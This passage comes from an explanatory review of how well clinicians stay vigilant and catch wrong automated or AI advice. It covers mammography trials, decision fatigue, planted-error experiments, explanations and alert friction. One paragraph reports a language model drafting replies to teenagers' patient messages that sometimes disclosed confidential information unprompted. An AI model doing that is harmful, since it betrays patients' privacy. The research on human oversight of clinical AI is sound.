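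where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer starts by reporting 80% of signals and raises a false alarm on 10% of non-signals, which gives a d′ of 2.1. An hour later the observer reports only 60% of signals. If false alarms have dropped to 3%, d′ is still 2.1, and the observer has only become more cautious. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has fallen to 1.5, and the observer really has become worse at telling the two apart.

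Psychologists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether observers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Some early investigators linked slow displays to a stricter criterion and fast ones to lost sensitivity. But in many experiments observers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so the false alarm rate has no room to fall and a stricter criterion produces the same figures as lost sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent analyses point most consistently to a stricter criterion and to brief lapses of attention. A hospital could ask a nurse whose criterion is too strict to report weaker signs, but this would not prevent lapses.

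### A trial in breast screening

The double jump in Mackworth's test lasted only an instant. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. An interruptive alert does too, so the laboratory result might not apply to clinical work.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether attention runs down in the English breast-screening programme. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of roughly 40 women. If both read a batch in the same order and their vigilance falls, both will be least alert for the same women. The trial randomly assigned 37,688 batches, from 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, to have their two readers work in the same order or in opposite orders. If vigilance falls, pairs working in opposite orders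 should find more cancers, because one reader would still be fresh for the images the other reached last.

The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. The researchers had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which excludes a gain of that size.

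Changing the order had the same result at the 16 centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader as at the 30 where the second reader could see it, so seeing that decision probably doesn't explain why the change failed. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also followed the first reader through each batch. The odds of finding a cancer were almost identical for the first and the 40th case (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). Over the same 40 cases, the share of women the reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

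Readers thus became more selective as they went on, without finding fewer cancers. Observers in the laboratory studies also adopted a stricter criterion, but they missed more signals. Perhaps readers began each batch by recalling women on very slight evidence, so becoming stricter mostly spared healthy women from recall. Klein and Feltmate describe a similar pattern in experiments, where observers at first expect more targets than there are and then adjust.

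A batch of 40 mammograms takes 20 to 30 minutes to read. In the laboratory, attention usually finishes declining after 25 to 35 minutes, so some decline should have been visible within a batch. But a batch is much shorter than a shift, and the trial did not record readers' working hours or breaks. Readers examined a median of two batches a day. The team was already analysing longer sessions and different times of day, according to Medical Xpress' *Breast cancer detection rates of mammogram readers don't decline* (2016).

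These readers also had to decide about every woman, much as a physician must respond to every interruptive alert. The trial is little evidence that a nurse watching a ward's risk scores would stay attentive, because that task is closer to the one Mackworth's observers had.

### When the target is rare

The trial compared readers early and late in a batch, so it could not show whether they missed cancers at a steady rate throughout. They may have done so, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first showed this. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

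Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in clinical practice. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancer remained present in only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in routine work. The sitting lasted about three hours, so reading for that long did less to increase misses than whatever made routine work different.

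Rarity may not be the only difference. The radiologists called slightly more healthy cases suspicious in the laboratory (27%, against 20% in the clinic), where they knew that a false alarm would not send any woman for needless tests. If rarity only made people more cautious, as most experiments suggest, d′ would have stayed the same. The error rates that Evans and colleagues report give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. These figures are rough, because they pool several readers and come from only 50 cancers, but they suggest that something else about the setting contributed.

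Wrong advice from good software is also a rare target, so AHRQ's worry about reliable models fits better with the effect of rare targets than with the vigilance decrement. Suppose, and this is a large assumption, that reviewers caught wrong advice at the same rates at which Wolfe's observers found their targets. In 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer would miss 35 errors if 500 were wrong and 3 if 10 were wrong. Patients would be far safer with the better software, but the reviewer would catch 70% of its errors, compared with 93% of the worse software's.

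When most alerts are false, the true alert is the rare target. Unlike desensitisation, which depends on repetition, the low-prevalence effect depends on how rarely a true alert comes. It may also be hard to remedy, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as resistant to attempts to reduce it.

### Do decisions wear clinicians down?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people, who then turn to easier options. Linder and colleagues (2014) looked for it in antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections. *Ego depletion in the clinic*, in The Hospitalist, gives the sample as 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians. Compared with the first hour of a clinic session, the odds of a prescription were about the same in the second hour, 14% higher in the third and 26% higher in the fourth. The rise also appeared for infections that never call for antibiotics.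 The usual explanation is that writing a prescription takes less effort than explaining to a patient why it would not help.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same pattern in Israeli army clinics. In 95,809 visits for respiratory infections, physicians prescribed antibiotics 9.7% of the time between 8 and 9 a.m. and 8.8% of the time after 4 p.m. Across two million visits, however, the share of patients who received sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0% over the same hours. Referrals to the emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, though they were also at 3.0% around noon. Gutman and colleagues attribute these changes to fatigue.

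The problem with fatigue as an explanation is that it can account for a change in either direction. It would explain why physicians in Linder's study prescribed a drug more often. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* found that 20 outpatient physicians ordered fewer tests in the last hour than in the first, which fatigue would also explain. If the Israeli physicians had granted more sick leave in the afternoon, that too could have been explained as the easier choice, since it avoids an argument with the soldier.

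Patients who come late may also differ from those who come early. Suppose a nurse on a telephone helpline always gives the highest urgency rating to 40% of callers with serious complaints and to 5% of the rest. If 25% of morning callers and 45% of evening callers have serious complaints, the nurse will give the top rating to 14% of all callers in the morning and 21% in the evening. The nurse will seem to grow more cautious during the day, even though the way she or he rates each kind of caller hasn't changed. In the army clinics, soldiers who felt too ill for duty may have come first thing in the morning. Gutman and colleagues adjusted for differences between physicians, but not for how ill the patients were at each hour.

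Scheduling can have the same effect. If a receptionist fits the sickest same-day patients into the end of a session, prescriptions will rise towards the end. A physician who is running late may also prescribe to save time rather than because of fatigue.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that avoids most of these problems. The researchers used records from 1177, a Swedish medical helpline where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. A journal accepted their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the new data, so they could not choose an interpretation after seeing the results. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

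In the early afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and both groups take calls from the same queue in an essentially random order. In the sample, the morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked just over half an hour and taken about four. Patient mix and time of day were therefore nearly the same for both groups, which differed only in how much work they had already done.

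The two groups rated calls almost identically. The morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher (95% interval from just below zero to 0.10), and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher (interval from 6% lower to 20% higher). Calls just before and just after a break also differed slightly, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Yet the share of calls given the top rating rose from 14.8% around eight in the morning to 21.1% around midnight, so a study that used time of day to measure fatigue, as many earlier ones did, could have reported an effect.

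The full dataset covers 231,076 calls, but the comparison between shifts uses at most 9,648 of them and the comparison around breaks uses 3,794. Andersson and colleagues calculate that the results are more than 22 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. That ratio is stronger evidence against large effects than small ones, because the alternative they tested against allowed for enormous effects. The study is good evidence against an effect like the one a co-author had earlier reported from an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. It also measured how nurses' ratings changed, not whether they were correct. A tired nurse could rate some callers too high and others too low without changing the average.

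The idea of decision fatigue grew out of a theory by the psychologist Roy Baumeister, in which self-control draws on a limited store that each effort depletes. That theory has replicated poorly. Hagger and colleagues in 2016 and Vohs and colleagues in 2021 each coordinated more than 20 laboratories, which ran experiments planned in advance, and both projects found an effect close to zero. These failures remove one explanation for decision fatigue but don't rule out decision fatigue itself. Andersson and colleagues derived their predictions without such a store, by assuming that tired people do less careful thinking because it takes them more effort. The helpline results count against that version too.

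### Sleep loss, long hours and wrong advice

Most of the Swedish shifts lasted six to eight hours and included a lunch break, and the main comparison took place in the afternoon. The results therefore do not apply to a physician who has been awake all night.

In one laboratory test used to study sleep loss, people press a button as soon as a timer appears. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects on this test from both partial sleep loss, of about four hours, and a night without sleep. The effects appear even in a three-minute test, so they do not depend on a long watch or a series of hard decisions. Reacting to a timer is much simpler than judging a drug interaction, so the size of these effects cannot be treated as a rate of clinical mistakes. But a physician who is prone to lapses in attention may click through an alert without taking it in.

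There is good evidence that attention is depleted in people who have slept too little, or who have spent half an hour watching a display on which almost nothing happens. The evidence that clinicians' judgement gets worse with each decision over an ordinary working day is weak. The rarity of errors probably causes reviewers to miss more of them than the number of decisions or the time of day does, and it would have this effect at any hour.

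None of these studies measured whether clinicians catch wrong automated advice less often later in a shift. The helpline nurses worked with decision support, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how they used it. Researchers could find out by adapting the method Evans and colleagues used in the clinic. They would insert fictitious cases with wrong advice at random hours and block any resulting order before it reached a patient. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case as out of the ordinary, so such a test can go unnoticed. The test would have to be large, because 50 wrong recommendations spread over a ten-hour shift would leave only five for each hour, and Evans and colleagues took nine months to insert 50 cancers.

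## How often do clinicians catch wrong advice?

Inserting errors into real clinical work is slow and carries some risk, so researchers mostly test clinicians on invented cases or stored images. They provide advice that seems to come from software, some of it deliberately wrong, and record how often clinicians follow the wrong advice. Because the researchers planted the errors, they don't have to work out from a chart afterwards whether the software or the clinician was right.

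### What the planted errors are compared with

Clinicians also make mistakes without advice, so a count of their wrong answers means little without a comparison. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation and produced likely diagnoses, but the physicians could see them in about half of the consultations, chosen at random. The errors were the assistant's own rather than ones planted by the researchers.

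When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see it. The 55.8% figure alone therefore overstates automation bias. Seeing the advice accounts for about 17 of those percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The cases were deliberately hard, which raised both figures. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

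Many experiments have no unaided group and instead compare wrong advice with right advice. The resulting difference is larger than the harm of wrong advice alone, because it also includes the benefit of right advice. Suppose physicians diagnose 75% of cases correctly by themselves, 85% with right advice and 65% with wrong advice. An experiment without an unaided group would show a loss of 20 points, although wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 10 points compared with working unaided.

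The experimental results don't translate directly into rates for clinical practice. In most of these experiments between a third and a half of the advice is wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, as they do with rare targets in images, clinicians would catch a smaller share in practice. Other differences could make the experiments underestimate how many errors are caught. Participants know that no patient will suffer if they are careless. They usually can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and no pharmacist checks their answer afterwards. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. The experiments are better evidence about what makes errors easier or harder to catch than about how many get through on a real ward.

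### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI, reports a summer 2025 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation, conventional references, or neither.

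Half of the physicians got the model's six recommendations unchanged. The other half got the same six, but the researchers had put errors into three of them. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. The preprint reports a statistically adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

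The weighting of items determines how much the main score depends on naming the right diagnosis. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives 18 points for the best top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative, and a point or less for each other item. A plan the researchers registered elsewhere in April 2025 gave the best diagnosis only two points. The weighting affects the size of the difference but probably not its existence, since scores for the top diagnosis alone also show a difference.

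The averages probably understate how much a planted error misled physicians, because both groups received the same advice on three of the cases. If the physicians with flawed advice also scored 90.5% for the top diagnosis on those three, they must have scored about 62% on the cases with planted errors to average 76.1% overall. Even 62% may overstate how often physicians who read the flawed advice caught the error. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of those who answered correctly may never have seen the error.

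The trial had no unaided group, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect the second group missing out on helpful advice rather than being harmed by wrong advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course made physicians more sceptical. It does show that they were still far from immune to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, even though consulting the advice was optional. They also had no patient to attend to and more than 12 minutes per case, which is longer than the median consultation at Penda. A newer model would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result doesn't depend much on how good the model was. Warning cues may be another remedy besides training, since they raised the scores of similar physicians in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral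 Nudges*.

### Experience, and how easy the advice is to check

Experience in the clinical task might protect clinicians against wrong advice better than training in AI does. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. For each image, they showed the radiologists a BI-RADS category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. According to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms.

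Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an estimated risk of cancer. Each resident saw one of two versions of each case, with either a reasonable estimate or a wrong one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for brain aneurysms with and without an AI system that sometimes marked normal vessels as aneurysms.

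The table shows the share of correct answers in the first two experiments. For the aneurysm scans, it shows the share of readings in which the reader correctly rated a scan as unremarkable even though the software had marked something.

| Task and readers | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% (right advice) | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% (right advice) | 24.8% |
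| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% (right advice) | 45.5% |
| Written breast cases, early-stage residents | 77.3% (right advice) | 45.3% |
| Written breast cases, advanced residents | 90.7% (right advice) | 89.3% |
| Aneurysm scans, inexperienced | 63.3% (no advice) | 23.3% |
| Aneurysm scans, moderately experienced | 60.0% (no advice) | 46.7% |
| Aneurysm scans, very experienced | 63.3% (no advice) | 63.3% |

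When the software suggested the right category for a mammogram, the least and most experienced radiologists differed by less than three points. A clear difference appeared only when the software was wrong, so a department that looked only at cases it got right could not tell which radiologists were checking its suggestions and which were copying them.

Experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in all three experiments, but the size of their advantage varied widely. The very experienced mammogram readers still went wrong more than half the time, while the most senior readers in the other two experiments were hardly affected. One plausible reason is that some advice is easier to check. Atman and colleagues described the findings in words, and the wrong risk estimates they used differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points. A resident who knew what the description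 meant could see that the number didn't fit. When the estimate was wrong, advanced residents' median confidence in it dropped from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while early-stage residents' confidence dropped only from 4 to 3. A radiologist choosing a BI-RADS category has to interpret the image first, and the line between neighbouring categories is often a matter of judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

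These groups are small. The unchanged result for the very experienced aneurysm readers rests on 30 readings, and Atman and colleagues had only ten residents at each level. Some of the early-stage residents' errors also came more from limited knowledge than from deference. Even with a reasonable risk estimate, they put malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group only 44% of the time. But they recommended the right next step for 92% of these cases when the estimate was reasonable and for 48% when it was wrong, so a misleading estimate could still lead them into many errors they would otherwise have avoided.

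### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Physicians did much better in an experiment with more obvious errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw an AI system's supposed recommendations and could revise the prescription. For two of the six patients, the researchers had made the recommendation far too high or far too low.

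Festor and colleagues asked physicians whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports that 92% rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes physicians who let the doses through and asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would have refused. Junior physicians asked for such an opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so the higher figure depends on a senior colleague being available.

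A few of the doses that physicians let through may reflect differences in clinical judgment. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that when the researchers tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, agreement with the safe and unsafe labels was 93%. Nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient with sepsis, and physicians' own prescriptions varied widely before they saw any advice, so stopping a "safe" dose was not necessarily a mistake either.

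But refusing good advice is also a problem, and a bigger one when bad advice is rare. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the 10, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. Refusing that many safe recommendations is reasonable if it prevents a dangerous overdose, but a system whose advice is refused so often may not be worth installing.

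Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the result, and the physicians were under no time pressure. They also had to choose a dose before seeing the recommendation and then answer a direct question about whether to stop it, two steps that hospital software seldom requires.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the participants, showed that physicians looked at the AI screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 960 fixations compared with 700 when it was safe. But they did not look longer at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart or monitor to investigate. They probably recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the one they already had in mind. That works well when the recommended dose is far from the physician's own, but it offers little protection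 against a wrong dose that is close to it.

The nurse then argued for the unsafe recommendation in one case per physician. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, dropped their objections. Two is too few to estimate how often this happens, but real clinicians work in teams, and a colleague who trusts the software can persuade them to accept advice they had correctly rejected.

### Advice that clinicians accept halfway

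With a dose or a percentage, clinicians can also move part of the way towards wrong advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

where I is the clinician's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees a suggestion of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Giving too much weight to such a figure is called anchoring.

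In the intensive care simulation, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. The weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician could therefore refuse to let a machine give an unsafe dose but still move their own prescription towards it, and an experiment that counts only refusals would record this as a catch.

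*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of influence in pathology. The researchers asked 28 trained experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. This estimate matters because a genetic test can give a false negative result if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts did the task unaided, then repeated it at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images had a time limit. The researchers planted no errors because the model already made many on images unlike those in its training data.

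The advice improved the experts' estimates overall. But in 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been on the right side of the 25% threshold for one type of genetic test moved to the wrong side, where the model's estimate was. Rosbach and colleagues call this percentage the automation bias rate and note that older studies in other specialties found rates between 6% and 11%.

These percentages are lower than the mammography results, but they have a different denominator. The 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those in which the model was right and could not have misled anyone. If the model had been on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images (an invented figure), experts would have followed it from a right answer to a wrong one in 28% of those cases. Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the model. An expert who estimates 26%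 one day could easily estimate 24% two weeks later, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided.

The anchoring result is more informative because it uses the full range of estimates. The experts gave the model's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and more when time was short. Under time pressure, they did not cross the threshold in the wrong direction more often, but their errors were larger when they did. More experienced experts relied less on the model. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an assisted answer is a poor sign that they have checked it.

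### Reviewing drafts

Clinicians increasingly review text written by software, such as visit notes and replies to patients. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to consultations and writes notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This fits the idea that people catch errors they can easily check. A clinician who was at the consultation can often see that a transcribed drug name is wrong.

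Missing information is harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. The same review describes omissions as particularly difficult to identify, and reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Clinicians in a busy clinic may not have that time. In imaging, Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also dropped sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

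*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used automated drafts of replies to patient messages and edited nearly all of those they did use. This suggests that clinicians do not approve drafts blindly, but it does not show that they catch the errors. Studies commonly measure how much of the text changed, and a physician can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong instruction in place. Safety depends on the share of wrong drafts that reach patients uncorrected.

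Reviewers will find some of those errors hard to anticipate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on messages sent from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, including some messages written by a parent or other adult. When an adult had written the message, the model correctly identified the writer 76% of the time. It disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases. A physician who has approved a hundred harmless drafts has little reason to expect one that reveals a teenager's use of contraception to her mother.

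Researchers have also looked for uncritical copying in real clinics. In a randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, they trained a program to distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by physicians who did not. The program did little better than chance, which the researchers regard as compelling evidence that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. This result is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but the two sets of notes would still have looked much the same if physicians had copied one wrong diagnosis in fifty.

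### Do explanations help?

A common proposal is to have the software show explanations for its recommendations, so that clinicians can see when its reasoning is bad. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, participants diagnosed nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They saw predictions from a standard AI model and from a systematically biased one, and some also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

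Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without any AI, according to McKnight's Senior Living. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, so explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the study measured unaided accuracy, it shows that wrong advice left clinicians less accurate than no advice, which the mammography and Pakistani results cannot show.

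Explanations in words can make clinicians less likely to catch wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement, and that among physicians the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The intensive care physicians may have done well partly because they had to prescribe before seeing the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

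An explanation probably helps a clinician catch wrong advice only if it contains something the clinician can verify and has time to verify. If a drug alert cites a recorded allergy, the physician can check it with the patient. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows which pixels influenced the model, but not whether the patient has pneumonia. A language model can write a fluent case for a wrong diagnosis by citing only the symptoms that fit.

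General warnings, which don't identify the cases a system got wrong, don't seem to be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### When imperfect advice is still worth having

Advice that misleads clinicians in some cases can still improve their decisions on average. Suppose it is right with probability p. When it is right, it raises clinicians' accuracy by g percentage points compared with working unaided, and when it is wrong, it lowers their accuracy by l points. The average effect is p·g − (1 − p)·l, so the advice helps when

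p·g > (1 − p)·l, or equivalently p > l ÷ (g + l)

With g = 10 and l = 50, p must exceed 50 ÷ 60, or about 83%. Software that is right 90% of the time raises accuracy by 4 points on average, while software right 80% of the time lowers it by 2. The threshold is high because each wrong recommendation cancels the benefit of five right ones.

Jabbour and colleagues' results give a rough idea of real values if we treat the standard model's predictions as right advice and the biased model's as wrong. Without explanations, g is 2.9 and l is 11.3, so the advice would have to be right about 80% of the time to break even. With explanations, the threshold falls to about 67%. The study was too imprecise to give much confidence in that improvement, but it illustrates how two small changes in clinicians' behaviour can together make a larger difference.

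Many tools could meet such a threshold. In the Spanish simulation, the assistant helped physicians include the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%, even though they may have followed some of its errors. A hospital therefore has to compare clinicians' results with and without a tool before rejecting it for mistakes they fail to catch.

Both g and l depend on clinicians as well as on the software. Clinicians reduce g when they disregard correct advice, as the intensive care physicians did with many safe doses and as clinicians in the Kenyan trial probably did with some of the red alerts they ignored. If better software makes errors rarer and clinicians check less, l goes up. An increase in l from 50 to 70 would raise the threshold in the example from 83% to 87.5%. The formula also counts every wrong answer equally, although a missed cancer is much worse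 than an unnecessary scan. A hospital could replace accuracy with a measure of harm, but it would then have to decide how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed cancer.

A good average can also hide harm to one group of patients. For example, software might be right 95% of the time for nine-tenths of patients but only 65% of the time for the other tenth, perhaps because its training data contained few people like them. It would be right 92% of the time overall. With g = 10 and l = 50, it would raise average accuracy by 5.2 percentage points but lower accuracy for the smaller group by 11 points.

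### Errors that software and clinicians share

Estimating the rate of missed errors by multiplying the software's error rate by the clinicians' assumes that clinicians do as well on the cases the software gets wrong as on any others. Under that assumption, if the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and clinicians working alone are wrong in 20% of cases, a reviewer would miss about 20 of the 100 errors.

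They probably don't, because some cases are hard for everyone. If clinicians working alone would get 60 of those 100 cases wrong, they could miss about 60 errors even if the software had no influence on them. As evidence of this overlap, the unaided Spanish physicians reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of the cases where it was wrong, without ever seeing it. A reviewer who has already made the same mistake will take the software's answer as confirmation.

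The advice also influences clinicians' judgment, perhaps most when they are unsure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which a deep-learning assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

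Plausible errors are the hardest to catch because clinicians mostly notice advice that conflicts with something they know. A tenfold overdose conflicts with every dose a physician has prescribed, but a clinician has to ask about a patient's fifth symptom to find the problem with a diagnosis that fits the other four. The experiments fit this account. Physicians stopped most of the extreme doses and advanced residents rejected nearly all of the glaring risk estimates, while subtle errors misled physicians who had trained for them. But these studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so they don't isolate the effect of plausibility.

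A reviewer's independence depends partly on where they get their information. If a patient's penicillin allergy is missing from the record, the software will treat penicillin as safe, and so will any physician who reads only that record, including a second reviewer. A nurse who asks the patient about allergies before giving the first dose has a much better chance of catching the error, even with less training than the physicians.

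## When does making clinicians stop and check help?

Friction is any effort, intended or not, that a clinician must make before acting on or refusing an automated recommendation. The intensive care physicians in the simulation, for example, had to choose a dose before seeing the one the software recommended. Hospitals add friction hoping that clinicians will use the pause to think. But clinicians can get through many pauses without thinking, and the delay can harm patients who need treatment quickly.

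### Forms of friction

| Form | What the clinician must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Click to close the alert | The clinician clicks without reading |
| Entering a reason | Choose or type a justification for an override | The clinician types nonsense, as some did in Riyadh |
| Hard stop | Meet a set condition before the order can go through | A patient who needs the drug waits for it |
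| Second reader | Obtain another person's reading or agreement | The second person relies on the same faulty record, or defers to the first |
| Committing first | Record a judgement before seeing the advice | The clinician clings to a wrong first guess |

Making clinicians do more to override a warning does not necessarily make them think more about it. In Leuven, physicians overrode most very severe warnings even though they had to enter a reason and a password. A typed reason is probably more useful to the pharmacist who reads it later than to the physician who writes it. Having clinicians commit to their own decision before they see the advice helps because it gives them something to compare the advice with.

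### When refusing takes more effort than accepting

Friction is often lopsided. Suppose a program proposes a dose, and a physician can accept it with one click but must write a justification to change it. Let q be the probability, in the physician's view, that the dose is wrong. Let H be the harm of following wrong advice, L the harm of refusing right advice, and e the extra effort of refusing, in the same units. A physician who weighs these will refuse when

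q·H > (1 − q)·L + e, or equivalently q > (L + e) ÷ (H + L)

If H and L are both 10 and refusing takes no extra effort, the physician refuses any dose that is more likely wrong than right. If e is 4, the threshold rises to 70%, so a physician who is 60% sure that the dose is wrong will accept it. An effort worth 4 is plausible beside a harm of 10 because the physician feels the typing immediately and may never see the harm.

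Most drug alerts, by contrast, are easier to dismiss than to follow. Dismissing one takes a click, while following it means cancelling the order, finding another drug and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. The sinusitis alert at Henry Ford reduced that effort by offering ready-filled prescriptions. This makes sense when the recommended drug suits nearly every patient for whom the alert appears. Requiring a written reason for refusal likewise makes sense when the software is usually right. When 92% of alerts are false, most of the reasons have to be written by physicians who have made no mistake.

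### The warfarin trial

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a much stronger form of friction at two medical centres in Philadelphia. Their alert targeted orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine, the health system where Strom worked, describes the alert as a "nearly hard stop" that blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient method to certify that it was needed. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, the clinician had to call the pharmacy.

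The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a near-hard-stop alert or to usual practice. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were desirable for 111 of 194 near-hard-stop alerts (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

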